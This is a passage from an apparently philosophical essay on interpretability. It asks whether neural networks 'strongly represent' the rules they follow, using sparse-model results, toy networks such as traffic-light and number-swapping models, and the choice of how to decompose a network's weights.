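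Sparse models need much more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same level of skill. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They reported early results from linking sparse models to ordinary ones, which could make the method useful for existing networks.

### What remains of the criterion

The evidence so far supports the view that networks don't strongly represent rules that exist only in their weights. The networks for modular addition, colours and quotation marks all execute their rules, or something close to them, but none has been shown to contain a statement of its rule. This conclusion comes from applying the criterion, so it doesn't show that the criterion fails to apply. It also doesn't extend to every rule a network uses. When a language model takes an unfamiliar rule from its prompt,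 the text of the rule can be changed separately, and the behaviour changes with it.

It might be better to say that strong representation comes in degrees. Degrees work well for describing whether a rule has a part of its own. Removing the swapping network's first instruction doesn't damage the second, while removing the rule for red lights weakens each of the other rules by a quarter, so the instruction is more separate than the red-light rule. A researcher could report such figures for any rule, as long as they say which other abilities they tested. Degrees are less helpful for deciding whether the part has content, meaning that it states the rule. A part that affects only one rule could still be like the elasticity of a rubber band, which affects how the band stretches but doesn't state anything about stretching, even to a small degree.

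The remaining option is to apply the criterion only under a stated decomposition. Hahn and Chater said that any claim about rules must specify a level, and for networks it must also specify how the observer divides up the activations or weights. This choice can settle the result. Dividing the traffic network's weights into three pieces gives "if amber, slow down" its own part, but dividing them into two makes the rules for amber and green share a part. To guard against this, researchers can fix the method of decomposition before looking for a particular rule, repeat it from different random starting points, and check that removing a piece has the predicted effect on new inputs. Since several procedures can match one network perfectly, more than one decomposition may pass these checks. Whether a rule has its own part then depends on which of them we use, and there may be nothing further to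 discover.

This option seems the most workable, but it applies mainly to weak representation. Under one decomposition, the swapping network has a piece of its weights that moves the first number to second place. Under another, it has a piece that reverses the sign of the difference. Neither decomposition gives the network a process that reads the piece as an instruction. A decomposition can show an engineer where to make a change, but strong representation also requires a state that has the rule as its content, and redescribing the weights can't create that state.
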